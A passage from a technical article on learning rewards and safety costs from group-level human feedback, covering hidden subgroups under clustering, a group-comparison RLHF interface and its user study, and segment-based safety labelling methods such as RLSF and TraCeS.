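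An important difference is that "pneumothorax" is the correct label for a patient without a drain, while "better than A and B" is the wrong label for a spill. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report a closer match in a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, where only 60% of the cases with degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". The AUC for this subgroup was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. Wrong labels were probably only part of the reason, because the signs of the disease are also hard to see.

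A classifier also has no influence over which X-rays it receives, so its errors on patients without drains stay about as common as those patients are. But a policy can turn a rare error into its normal behaviour, because its actions affect which states it reaches.

### Can clustering find the hidden subgroup?

If clustering hides a subgroup under one label, a finer clustering might reveal it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means to the features the network had calculated for each X-ray. For pneumothorax, this produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of cases had a drain and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On the bone and joint X-rays, k-means didn't separate the subgroups usefully.

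In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) built a method called George on this idea. It trains an ordinary classifier, clusters that classifier's features within each class, and then trains a second classifier to minimise the highest average loss among the clusters.

One test was to tell blond people from others in photographs of faces. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and an ordinary classifier was 40% accurate on its worst subgroup. George raised this to 54%, but the same training with the true subgroups reached 89%. The clusters were the weak point, since only about 14% of the faces in the cluster that best matched blond men were blond men. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered embeddings from a large pretrained image model instead, that share rose to 93% and worst-subgroup accuracy rose to 87%. But on their other datasets, the pretrained embeddings did worse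 than George's usual features.

George can work with impure clusters because every face keeps its own correct label, and the clusters only determine which faces get more weight in training. Applying a group label to a cluster that was only 14% blond men would do far more damage.

Sohoni and colleagues also found that standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. These methods can't be expected to give a single spill among 100 states its own cluster.

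They argue that if two subgroups have identical features, no clustering can separate them, but the classifier will also perform equally well on both, so a large gap in accuracy means that the features differ. This argument holds only because the two subgroups share the same correct label. An upright glass and a spilt one need different rewards, so if their features are identical, the reward model can be right about 99 states in C and wrong about the last one, and the error can't be detected from the features.

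*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later tested such methods more widely, in 1,235 settings that each had a known subgroup on which a model did badly. Existing methods, including George, found the subgroup in at most 23% of the settings, and the new Domino method found it in 36%. On medical images, the classifier's own features worked fairly well when the classifier relied on a shortcut such as a chest drain. They were the worst option for subgroups that were rare or had many wrong labels, and the spill is both rare and wrongly labelled.

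Domino also uses each item's label to find the model's mistakes. With group labels, this would miss the spill, because the model's prediction agrees with the recorded label.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, removed the labels from Domino's clustering step and still found a group of 738 skin lesion images on which a classifier was right only 5% of the time. Clustering can therefore pick out a suspicious group without using labels. But Bissoto and colleagues could calculate the 5% only because each image had its own diagnosis, whereas the 100 states in cluster C have only the label they share.

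## Comparing groups of behaviours: a 2025 interface and its user study

In the spilt-glass example, the person missed the outlier because it was one dot among 100. Kompatscher and colleagues built an interface that makes outliers easier to spot. It plays the members of two groups as short videos, and the person can remove any that don't belong before choosing the better group. The program then draws far fewer pairs from each choice than CLRVis does, which makes a mistake easier to correct later.

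Ten experts tried the interface, and nearly all produced training data faster than with single comparisons. It is less certain that their robots learned better, and the study did not measure what happened to outliers.

The person judges one-second clips of 30 frames instead of single states. Zhang and colleagues had suggested this extension because a still picture cannot show whether a robot is doing a backflip. Kompatscher and colleagues used their interface to teach robots three new movements. A two-legged runner learned to stand up from 601 pairs of clips, a walker learned to do the splits from 616, and a hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032. Each movement took 34 to 40 minutes of human work. These cases show that the method can teach movements that have no reward formula, but Kompatscher and colleagues did not compare it with another method on these movements.

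### Grouping the clips

To group the clips, a program needs to measure the distance between two movements. Comparing them frame by frame works badly, because two identical hops look different throughout if one starts slightly later. Dynamic time warping avoids this by stretching and compressing time until the movements line up as well as possible, then adding up the remaining differences to get the distance.

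Suppose the height of a robot's foot over five frames is 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 in one clip and 0, 1, 2, 1, 1 in another. Frame by frame, the differences are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 3. Dynamic time warping can match both zeros in the first clip to the single zero in the second, and the last 1 in the first clip to the last two in the second. All the matched heights are then equal, so the distance is 0.

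This is sensible for hops, but it can hide differences that matter. Suppose one robot arm reaches its target immediately and stays there, while another arrives in the last frame. If the program compares only positions, it can line up the two movements perfectly. The two clips could then end up in the same group, even though their returns would be very different because the first arm is on target for almost the whole clip.

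The program then uses the distances to perform agglomerative hierarchical clustering. Each clip starts as its own group, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. The merges form a tree, in which a small branch might hold three nearly identical falls and a larger one might hold all the falls in the batch.

A clip that is far from all the others usually merges late, so it tends to stay on its own branch. This is an advantage over t-SNE, which pulls isolated points towards the rest. It doesn't help with a clip that closely resembles its neighbours but deserves a very different reward.

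Kompatscher and colleagues compared hierarchical clustering with PCA and t-SNE in ten runs of an environment whose true reward was known. A program clustered the points on the two-dimensional PCA and t-SNE maps, and took the groups for hierarchical clustering directly from the tree. They scored each method by the variance of the true reward within each group, where lower is better.

Hierarchical clustering had significantly lower variance than PCA (t = 6.54, p = 0.0001) and t-SNE (t = 4.47, p = 0.0016) in paired t-tests, which compare two methods run by run.

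The result is convincing for the task tested, but it doesn't show how well a person would group the states. In CLRVis, someone looks at the states and draws the groups by hand, which could produce better or worse groups than a clustering program. Variance tends to fall as groups get smaller, so the comparison is fair only if the methods produced groups of similar size. A low average variance also doesn't rule out a few bad outliers.

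### Choosing and editing two groups

The interface draws the tree as a set of rings, which Kompatscher and colleagues call a hierarchical radial chart. The innermost ring has a segment for each clip, and segments further out stand for larger groups. A comparison goes like this:

1. The person clicks on two segments, or accepts two groups that the program suggests. Clicking on an outer segment selects every clip in that branch.
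2. The clips of both groups play side by side in a second window.
3. The person can remove a clip, add one, or move one to the other group.
4. The person chooses the group that is closer to the desired behaviour.
5. The program turns the choice into pairs of clips for training the reward model.

Coloured lines across the middle of the chart show which clips the person has already compared, and grey lines show suggestions. The chart leaves out the predicted rewards so that they don't influence the person's choice.

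A drawback is that the segments show nothing about the clips until the person selects them. One expert suggested showing a preview when the mouse hovers over a clip. CLRVis already had this feature for still images.

### Removing outliers by hand

Step 3 is the main defence against outliers. The idea comes from image-labelling tools. Zhang and colleagues describe two from 2020 that let a person remove individual items from a cluster before labelling the rest. Researchers had tested both mainly on handwritten digits, where an item either belongs to a category or doesn't. Rewards vary continuously, so the person also has to decide how much worse a clip must be to be worth removing.

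Removing a clip and moving it have different effects. Suppose the person is comparing cluster C, where the arm is on target, with cluster A, where it is far away, and notices the spill in C. Removing the spill prevents the wrong pairs but leaves the spill without a label, so the reward model may still give it a high reward because the arm is on target. Moving the spill to A is better because it then belongs to the losing group, and the reward model learns that it is worse than the states in C.

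Either remedy depends on the person noticing the spill, which is realistic with eight clips on the screen but much less so with 100. Kompatscher and colleagues limited suggested groups to eight clips in their simulations because larger groups could be hard for a person to compare. They also recommend sampling fewer than 200 clips per round.

The user study doesn't report how often the experts removed or moved a clip, so its results apply to the interface as a whole and can't show how much the editing contributed.

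### Which groups the program suggests

Nobody can compare every pair of groups in a large batch, and the most obvious comparisons may teach the wrong behaviour. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk, which at first mostly falls over. If the person only ever prefers standing to lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. The person also has to make less obvious comparisons, such as preferring crawling forward to lying still.

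The program looks for useful comparisons with an ensemble of three small neural networks. All three learn to predict rewards from the person's answers, but they start from different random settings. When the answers so far say little about two clips, the networks' predictions tend to differ, and a new answer is likely to be informative. Christiano and colleagues chose single pairs this way. For two groups, the program calculates a score:

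score = v_inter / (r × v_intra + ε)

The program computes v_inter by forming every pair with one clip from each group, measuring how much the three networks' predictions vary for each pair, and averaging the results. A high value means the networks' predictions differ on how the groups compare. The term v_intra is the same average for pairs within each group. The ratio r is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller one. The last term, ε, is a tiny number such as 0.00000001 that prevents division by zero.

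For example, if v_inter is 2, v_intra is 0.5 and both groups have eight clips, the score is 2 / 0.5 = 4. If one group has four clips instead, r is 2 and the score falls to 2. If the groups are equal in size but v_intra is 2, the score is 1. The program suggests the pair of groups with the highest score.

The aim is to suggest groups that are similar in size and internally uniform. But v_intra measures how much the networks disagree, not how much the clips in a group differ in reward, so it cannot flag an outlier when the networks agree about it. If all three networks put one clip five points below the rest of its group, v_intra stays low even though the group is clearly mixed. It also stays low if all three wrongly rate a spill as a success.

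### Fewer pairs from each choice

If the two groups have m and n clips, CLRVis's rule would produce m × n pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues draw only as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, max(m, n), and make sure every clip appears at least once. Groups of 8 and 5 clips give 8 pairs instead of 40.

The researchers had tried using all the pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in local optima, where no small change improves a policy but a very different policy would do better. For example, a robot can get stuck standing still if its first attempts at a step make it fall over. The researchers argue that drawing fewer pairs keeps the reward model from overfitting to a poor reward.

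One possible reason is that using all the pairs gives large groups too much influence. A choice between two groups of 50 clips produces 2,500 pairs, while a choice between two groups of five produces 25, so the first counts 100 times as much even though each was a single decision. With the smaller sample, it counts ten times as much. This makes an easy early choice between large groups, such as standing over lying down, less likely to overwhelm a later choice between smaller ones.

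Kompatscher and colleagues give no figures for how often policies got stuck under either rule. Zhang and colleagues had also seen policies get stuck but suspected that the states on the map were too similar, so they added random actions. Both explanations could be right.

The new rule doesn't reduce the share of wrong pairs. Three clusters of 100 states give three cluster comparisons with 100 pairs each, or 300 pairs in total. The overlooked spill in C appears once against A and once against B, and is wrongly preferred both times. Two wrong pairs out of 300 is 0.67%, the same share as 200 out of 30,000 under the old rule.

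It also doesn't change which states get the same reward. If the reward model is a table with the same penalty on large rewards as before, the best fit gives −0.59 to every state in A, 0 to every state in B and 0.59 to every state in C, including the spill. With all 30,000 pairs, the values were −3.4, 0 and 3.4. The smaller gaps mean that the model predicts preferences with less certainty, but the spill still gets the same reward as a success.

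The big difference is in how easily the person can correct the mistake. As before, consider only the comparisons with A, keep A's reward fixed and leave out the penalty. When the spill had 100 wrong pairs against A, ten correct answers still left it 2.3 above A. Now it has only one wrong pair against A, and ten correct answers put it

ln(10 / 1) = 2.3

below A. Two correct answers would be enough to put it below A at all, where 101 were necessary before. At 3 seconds per answer, this takes 6 seconds instead of about five minutes.

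### The simulation

Kompatscher and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. A program stood in for the person, and it judged clips by their true reward plus random noise. They compared three ways of giving feedback, each with 400 comparisons:

- In pairwise comparison, the program judged single pairs of clips that the ensemble was uncertain about.
- In automatic grouping, it judged groups with the highest suggestion score.
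- In interactive grouping, it chose the groups itself and tried to cover the whole range from bad behaviour to good.

The table gives the average true reward of the final policies, with the standard deviation in brackets. Higher is better in every row, but the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Pairwise | Automatic grouping | Interactive grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 (471) | 1,754 (851) | 2,053 (443) |
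| HalfCheetah | 579 (195) | 1,372 (799) | 1,269 (1,583) |
| Walker | 92 (155) | 118 (268) | 603 (642) |
| Reacher | −280 (110) | −239 (78) | −202 (49) |
| MountainCar | 18,059 (389) | 18,363 (263) | 18,259 (261) |
| GridWorld | 762 (85) | 712 (23) | 770 (31) |

Interactive grouping had a higher average reward than pairwise comparison on all six tasks, although the differences on MountainCar and GridWorld were small compared with the variation between runs. To combine the tasks, Kompatscher and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 1. They report that interactive grouping was 69.3% better than pairwise comparison on this scale (p = 0.009). Automatic grouping was 41.3% better, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.107).

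These percentages are probably differences on the rescaled axis rather than ordinary ratios. Interactive grouping is also reported as 28.0% better than automatic grouping, which is exactly 69.3 minus 41.3, whereas ordinary ratios would give about 20%. On this reading, "69% better" would mean an improvement of 0.69 times the width of the middle half of the results, not that the robots earned 69% more reward.

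Grouping also produced more training data from the same 400 comparisons. Pairwise comparison gave 400 pairs, interactive grouping 690 on average, and automatic grouping 1,209. To test whether the extra data explained the results, Kompatscher and colleagues reran the simulation with the same number of pairs for each method. Interactive grouping scored 0.920 on the rescaled axis, pairwise comparison 0.582, and automatic grouping −0.003.

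Automatic grouping was now significantly worse than pairwise comparison (p = 0.035). Its pairs were therefore less useful, on average, than direct judgements, and it had done well earlier because it produced three times as many of them. Producing more pairs is still an advantage if people can judge two groups almost as quickly as two clips.

Interactive grouping kept its lead, but its advantage over pairwise comparison was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The lead may also come more from how the groups were chosen than from the grouping itself. The simulated user chose groups by their true average returns, which a real person can only estimate by watching clips. The simulation therefore cannot separate the benefit of judging groups from the benefit of choosing good comparisons. A test that let the pairwise user choose single clips by their true returns would have helped separate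 the two.

The simulation also protected both grouping methods from many outliers, because the simulated user skipped a comparison if the rewards of the two groups overlapped too much. A spill that was worse than every clip in the other group could cause enough overlap for the simulated user to skip the comparison. As with the simulated human in CLRVis, this safeguard depended on the true rewards, which a real person doesn't have.

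### Ten experts

The user study is the stronger test because real people had to find and judge the groups. Kompatscher and colleagues recruited ten people with at least a year of reinforcement learning experience, whereas Zhang and colleagues had run CLRVis with a real person only a few times.

After half an hour of practice, each expert trained Hopper, a one-legged robot, once with the new interface and once with ordinary pairwise comparison. The order of the tools varied between experts. With each tool, an expert gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds, and the program retrained the models after each round. The experts were told to prefer movement to the right and to use height as a tiebreaker. With the new interface, they were also asked to follow the program's suggestions two thirds of the time.

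| | Pairwise comparison | Group interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of pairs in 21 minutes | 204 | 381 |
| Wrong pairs | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the final policy | 648 | 1,043 |

The experts produced 86.7% more pairs with the group interface than with pairwise comparison, and nine of the ten showed an increase. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Faster Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an earlier master's thesis on the same approach, reports an increase of 71.2%. The time saving is therefore fairly well supported for this task, though it is much smaller than the sevenfold saving CLRVis achieved on Cheetah in simulation.

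These numbers count pairs in the training data. One choice between groups can produce several pairs, so the experts did not necessarily make more decisions. They took about 6.2 seconds per pair with pairwise comparison and 3.3 seconds with the group interface. The pairwise time is about twice the 3 seconds that Zhang and colleagues assumed for single comparisons, which suggests that their baseline was indeed generous.

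The average reward was 60.9% higher with the group interface, but Kompatscher and colleagues say the sample is too small to claim statistical significance. Seven of the ten experts trained a better policy with it. If the two tools were equally good, seven or more experts would still do better with the group interface 17% of the time. The group interface also produced the four best policies, so it may work particularly well for people who master it.

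*Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, an announcement from FCAI, the Finnish research centre where some of the team work, opens with an improvement of 60% and mentions the limited number of participants only later. It would have been safer to lead with the increase in the number of pairs.

Some experts gave more preferences with the group interface than with pairwise comparison, but the resulting policies earned a lower reward. Kompatscher and colleagues suggest that a person who pays little attention or judges too broadly can produce a lot of poor feedback with the group interface.

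The experts rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. The expert who trained the best policy called it "more cognitively demanding". *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) presents the interface as a way to reduce the burden of giving feedback while maintaining quality. That claim is fair for time per pair but doubtful if burden includes mental effort, which could matter more over a working day than over 21 minutes.

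### Why groups might produce fewer errors

Kompatscher and colleagues found that errors fell from 12.8% to 10.8% with group comparisons, and they call for research into when this happens. They acknowledge that outliers could make such comparisons less accurate.

They attribute this to random errors of perception averaging out. Suppose one clip is truly better than another by 1 point, and the person's impression of each clip is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The person will choose the wrong clip 24% of the time. If the person instead compares two groups of eight clips whose average rewards differ by 1 point, and averages independent impressions of the clips in each group, the error rate falls to 2.3%.

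The simulation assumes this kind of averaging, so its lower error rate is not independent evidence that people do it. Research on perception gives some reason to doubt that they do. *Tracking two pleasures* reviews studies in which people reported the average of several items, such as their size. These reports were no more precise than reports about single items, and precision did not improve with more items. This suggests that much of the noise arises after people have combined the items, so averaging cannot reduce it.

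People also tend to give outliers less weight. *Global and local interference effects in ensemble encoding* reports results consistent with this from a study of how people judge sets of items. *Robust averaging of emotional faces and its association with psychotic-like experiences* describes the same tendency as a way of reducing noise in decisions. Ignoring an odd item is sensible when estimating an average, but it is a problem when every member of the group will receive the same label. None of this research used clips of robots, and people told to look for outliers may do better.

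Even a perfect judgement of two groups can produce wrongly ordered pairs of clips. Suppose the person correctly sees that one group is better by 1 point on average, but the rewards within each group vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the rewards follow a bell curve, a random pair with one clip from each group will be in the wrong order 24% of the time, the same error rate as for the noisy judgement of single clips. Averaging helps only if the groups are fairly uniform, a condition that Kompatscher and colleagues also state.

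The lower error rate in the user study could have another cause. With pairwise comparison, the program chose pairs on which the networks disagreed, and many of these were probably close calls. With the group interface, the experts found about a third of the comparisons themselves and could choose clearer ones. The difference is also only two percentage points, and the pairs are not independent observations because several can come from the same choice.

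The group interface had a lower error rate but led to more errors in total. At the average rates, an expert produced about 26 wrong pairs with pairwise comparison and 41 with the group interface. The number of correct pairs rose much more, from about 178 to 340, so the extra errors may well be worth accepting. Some of the errors may not be the experts' mistakes, because the true reward for a robot like Hopper usually includes a penalty for effort, while the instructions covered only movement and height.

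The error rate also doesn't distinguish between a clip that was slightly worse than its group and one that was disastrous. In a session with 381 pairs, an overlooked outlier in one comparison between groups of equal size adds one wrong pair and raises the error rate by 0.3 percentage points, whether the outlier is a slightly shorter hop or a fall.

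## One label for a stretch of behaviour: safety feedback on segments

A person who compares two groups of clips judges each group as a whole, so one bad clip among eight may make little difference. In safety feedback, however, a single bad moment often decides the label for the whole group. For example, an hour-long drive that ends in a collision would be labelled unsafe, even if the driving was careful until then.

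The group here is a segment, a run of consecutive states from one attempt. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, by Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, uses safety labels on whole segments to teach simulated robots what to avoid. Their method, RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), needs as little as one label per 1,000 states on some tasks. The tradeoff is that some harmless states are labelled unsafe.

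### The average and the worst member

Suppose a group contains 99 states worth 1 point each and one spilt glass worth −10. Its average is 0.89, so anyone who ranks groups by average reward, as the simulated human in CLRVis did, would place it above a group of 100 states worth 0.5 each. The spill would then get the same good label as the other 99 states. If the label depends on the worst state instead, the whole group is labelled unsafe, which is right for the spill but wrong for the 99 harmless states.

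*Weak to Strong Learning from Aggregate Labels* (Makhija and Saket, 2024) defines both rules for items whose own labels are 0 or 1. In learning from label proportions, the group's label is the average of its members' labels. In multiple-instance learning, it is 1 if at least one member's label is 1, and 0 otherwise. If 1 means unsafe, the group with the spill gets 0.01 under the first rule and 1 under the second. Under both rules, the aim is to work out each member's label.

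The worst-member rule gives the wrong label to 99% of this group's members, but it can still work for segments because similar states appear in many of them. The arm passes through the same positions on safe and unsafe attempts, so a harmless position receives both labels, while a spill receives only unsafe ones. On a CLRVis map, a state normally belongs to only one cluster, so a harmless state labelled unsafe has no second label to correct the first.

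### From a segment's label to a cost for each state

RLSF separates the reward for doing the task from a cost for unsafe behaviour. The reward is known in advance. For a self-driving car, it might be the time taken to reach the destination. The cost is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one, and the system has to learn it from feedback. (Strictly, the cost depends on both the state and the action taken in it.) The policy maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit the designers set.

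The evaluator watches the whole attempt, then marks each segment as safe or unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose the worst-member rule because they expected people to be less consistent if they had to count unsafe states or decide for themselves how many were too many.

Let p be the network's estimate of the probability that a state is safe. A segment is safe only if all its states are, so

P(segment safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

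The obvious way to fit the network, making the evaluator's labels as probable as possible under this formula, fails for long segments. If the network gives each of 500 states a 99% chance of being safe, the whole segment has only a 0.7% chance, and at 90% per state the chance is practically zero. When Chirra and colleagues tried this method, the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the network, quickly vanished or exploded.

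For unsafe segments, they therefore replaced 1 − p₁p₂…pₖ, the exact probability that at least one state is unsafe, with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ), the probability that every state is unsafe.

Suppose a segment has three states with p = 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the evaluator marks it unsafe. The exact formula gives this label a probability of 0.919 and a loss of 0.08, because the third state is probably unsafe. The replacement gives a probability of 0.009 and a loss of 4.7, nearly all of it from the two states with p = 0.9.

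In practice, the replacement means copying the segment's label onto every state in it and training an ordinary classifier on the copies. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe state always gets the label "unsafe", while a safe state can get a mixture. The best fit is then simply a proportion:

p = (times seen in safe segments) / (times seen in all segments)

Suppose the arm passes over the middle of the table in 100 segments, and 10 of them contain a spill somewhere. That position has an unsafe score (1 − p) of 0.1, and the spill has a score of 1.0. RLSF sets the cost to 1 when the score is above 0.5, so it classifies both correctly.

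### When a safe state gets the blame

Just before the collision, the arm is a centimetre from the glass and moving fast, but the glass is still upright, so the state is safe. If the arm has hit the glass every time, this state appears only in unsafe segments and also scores 1.0. More data from the same policy cannot separate it from the spill, because the two always get the same labels.

This mistake is often harmless, since the arm should avoid any state from which it can no longer stop. It matters if a more skilful policy could brake in time, because the learned cost then discourages a safe route.

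A state can also be falsely labelled unsafe without appearing in every segment that has a spill. If 60 of the 100 segments that contain it are unsafe, it scores 0.6 and counts as unsafe. But when the evaluator is always right, a single safe segment proves that every state in it is safe, so any one of the other 40 segments is enough to show that this state is safe. Copying the labels discards that proof, which the exact formula would use, and in effect takes a majority vote.

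A majority vote does have an advantage, because real people overlook things. If the evaluator misses the spill in 10% of the segments that contain it, the spill still scores 0.9. Under the exact formula, even one missed spill would be strong evidence that a spill is safe. Neither approach helps if the evaluator usually misses the spill, for example because the camera doesn't show the glass.

Chirra and colleagues prove that, with a perfect evaluator, RLSF never underestimates a policy's cost. The learned cost exceeds the true cost by exactly as much as the policy visits safe states misclassified as unsafe, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state and that the fit is perfect, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a neural network trained on a sample.

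Chirra and colleagues expect these errors to become rarer with more data or shorter segments, though only single-state feedback is certain to remove them. More data helps only if it includes safe segments that contain the wrongly blamed state. The policy may prevent this, because once a safe state has a high cost, the policy avoids it and the evaluator sees no further examples.

The opposite error, giving an unsafe state too low a cost, tends to correct itself because the policy keeps visiting the state and the evaluator gets more chances to mark it. Chirra and colleagues suggest this difference is one reason policies became too cautious when the system kept only the feedback from roughly the last two rounds.

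### Which attempts the evaluator sees

RLSF sends an attempt to the evaluator for feedback only if it contains enough novel states, meaning states unlike any that the evaluator has already labelled. To compare states, the program gives each one a short code. It draws a set of random directions and records whether the state's list of numbers points towards (+) or away from (−) each direction. With three directions, a code might be + − +. States with the same code count as the same state, and longer codes make finer distinctions.

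As the policy stabilises, fewer attempts contain anything novel, so the number of questions falls without a fixed schedule. In one comparison, selecting attempts by novelty produced about 1,950 questions on average. The alternatives had a budget of 2,000 questions and selected attempts either at random or by the network's uncertainty about them. Selecting by novelty gave the best results, although the comparison used only three runs per method.

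The codes themselves group similar states without regard to safety. If an upright glass and a tipped one get the same code, the first spill doesn't count as novel, and the evaluator may never see that attempt.

### The experiments

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on simulated robots and on three driving scenarios. In seven tasks, each label covered an entire attempt of 500 or 1,000 steps. In the two Circle tasks, for example, the agent has to circle a point without crossing a boundary on either side, and the walking and running robots have to stay below a speed limit.

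The table covers six of these tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm for constrained problems, produced the known-cost policies using the true cost. "Unsafe" is the share of steps on which the agent broke the rule.

| Task | Labels | Return, learned cost | Unsafe | Return, known cost | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 36.4 | 1.90% | 45.3 | 0.40% |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 9.4 | 0.54% | 14.3 | 0.84% |
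| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 16.1 | 0.01% | 22.6 | 3.91% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 2,113 | 0.06% | 2,787 | 0.42% |
| Hopper | 1,925 | 1,409 | 0.29% | 1,705 | 0.19% |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 2,783 | 0.05% | 2,947 | 0.16% |

The policies trained on the learned cost were mostly very safe but earned less reward. This fits the proof, because an overestimated cost should make a policy too cautious. Part of the gap, though, comes from comparing RLSF's average over six runs with the best run using the known cost. On Car Circle, where the overestimate was larger, raising the cost limit to compensate improved the results. But a designer cannot know the right increase in advance, and too large an increase removes the safety guarantee.

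The two baselines without access to the true cost learned by imitating good attempts and avoiding bad ones. They did worse than RLSF despite receiving about ten times as many labels, one for every attempt. On HalfCheetah, one baseline had a return of 3,032 but broke the speed limit on 59% of steps, while the other never broke it but had a return of only 257.

A cost learned with one robot can also help train another. Chirra and colleagues learned the cost for Circle with a simple point-shaped robot, using information about the task but not the robot's body. They then used that cost, without new feedback, to train a four-legged robot. It earned a reward of 2.00, and 0.18% of its steps were unsafe, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% when trained with the true cost.

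On the remaining tasks, each "segment" was a single state. In some of these tasks, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, and labelling whole attempts made the learned cost much too high. In the driving scenarios, the untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe.

If each state has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a segment of 69 steps is unsafe half the time, but a segment of 500 steps is unsafe 99% of the time. Labels on 500-step segments would therefore carry little information, because almost all of them would be the same.

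Labelling states one at a time takes a lot of work, however. For one obstacle task, Point Goal, the evaluator labelled 7,892 attempts of 1,000 steps each, or nearly 8 million states. It could do this only because it was a script with access to the true cost. No people took part in any of the experiments, so the results show that the learning method works with error-free labels, but not how well people can provide them.

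### Letting the model work out which steps mattered

Multiple-instance learning keeps the label on the group instead of copying it to each member. The model makes a prediction for each member, and training adjusts these predictions until, in combination, they match the group's label. *SafeMIL* (2025) applies this idea to learning safe behaviour from recordings. It defines a group's members as unordered and independent of one another, but consecutive states have an order and depend on one another.

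Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, allowed for this in their reward models. They treat a whole attempt as the group and its return as the label. The model predicts a reward for each step, and training minimises the squared difference between the sum of these predictions and the labelled return. The label is therefore a total over the steps, as in the average rule, rather than the value of the worst step.

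In one task, Key, an agent earns 1 point for every step it spends in a treasure zone, but only if it has already picked up a key elsewhere. The model's input contains the agent's position and action but not whether it has the key. The same position can therefore be worth 0 or 1 point, and a person shown only that moment couldn't tell which. Three of the four models had a memory, which is a summary of earlier steps that the network carries forward.

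Because the true reward was a known formula, Early and colleagues could check the predicted reward for each step as well as the predicted return. The table gives the average squared error on new attempts over ten runs.

| Model for Key | Error in return | Error in single-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts the return directly | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, predicts rewards and adds them up | 0.488 | 0.002 |
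| The same, with a direct link to the current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The second model was the best at predicting returns. The model without memory had a return error more than 20 times larger, but the two models' single-step errors were about the same. Early and colleagues had to calculate the second model's single-step rewards by subtracting its predicted return up to one step from its predicted return up to the next, and nothing in training had checked those differences. Its single-step error also varied a lot between runs. In a simpler test with a hidden dial, this kind of model again had a much larger single-step error than the last two kinds (0.244, compared with 0.026 and 0.022), but it was also worse at predicting returns.

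The results for Key show that a model can match the group labels well and still be wrong about the members. For example, if it overrates one step by 5 points and underrates another by 5 points, the errors cancel out in the sum.

The last model in the table also produced the best agents overall and was robust to random label errors. On most measures, Early and colleagues had to swap at least 30% of the return labels before it performed as badly as the model without memory did with correct labels.

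A program calculated these labels as exact returns, which people would find much harder to give. Early and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people judge a sequence of experiences by giving extra weight to the most intense moment and to the end, rather than simply adding the experiences up. A person's label for a segment may therefore follow neither the average rule nor the worst-member rule.

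### What it takes to clear a harmless state

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) returns to safety labels and keeps the product of probabilities that RLSF dropped. Its network estimates the chance that an attempt has not yet broken the rules. Suppose this estimate is 0.98 after the first step, 0.97 after the second and 0.19 after the third, and then stays at 0.19. The third step multiplied the estimate by about 0.2, so it gets most of the blame, and the fourth step gets none. To keep long products stable, the program adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities and limits how far any single step can lower the total.

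The evaluator can also mark checkpoints. If an attempt was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation must have happened between steps 21 and 40. Unlike RLSF, the method doesn't require a known limit on acceptable cost. This suits rules that depend on the situation. For example, leaving the lane may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road.

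Low and colleagues report that the resulting policies satisfied the safety requirement across 12 simulated tasks. They describe the single-step values as useful substitutes for the true costs, not as the true costs themselves. Steps that occur mostly in rejected attempts tend to be treated as unsafe, including harmless steps that usually come before a violation.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, give a formal condition for when the worst-member rule can identify a harmless item as harmless. They study mathematical reasoning by language models, where one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. The condition is that, for any set of harmless items, the ratio of how often its members appear in bad groups to how often they appear in good groups must stay below some fixed number.

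The position over the middle of the table, with 10 unsafe segments and 90 safe ones, has a ratio of 1/9. A harmless state with 90 unsafe segments and 10 safe ones has a ratio of 9, which is still acceptable, although RLSF would classify the state as unsafe. The instant before the collision has no safe segments, so no number is large enough to bound its ratio. Jia and colleagues prove that, when this condition holds, their training objective is lowest when every item has its correct label.

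In practice, training may not reach that result. When Jia and colleagues first scored each solution by its most suspicious part, the model soon made meaningful predictions only for the complete solution and gave every earlier part the same trivial value. It could predict the label from the complete text without locating the mistake. They fixed this by taking a weighted average of all the parts, with more weight on the suspicious ones. If three parts have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37 and the maximum is 0.9. One moderate weighting gives 0.87, with every part still having some influence.

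Inconsistent labels are a separate problem, because no classifier can match all of them. Suppose an evaluator says that exactly one state is unsafe in each of the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C. If A is unsafe, B and C must both be safe, and if A is safe, they must both be unsafe. Either case contradicts the evaluator's answer for B–C.

Makhija and Saket use larger sets of conflicting pairs to show that boosting can fail under both rules. Boosting combines many mediocre classifiers into an accurate one, and it works reliably when every item has its own label. With group labels, boosting may not improve a method that gets a fair share of the groups right, though their examples don't rule out learning from consistent group labels.

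### How many labels per attempt?

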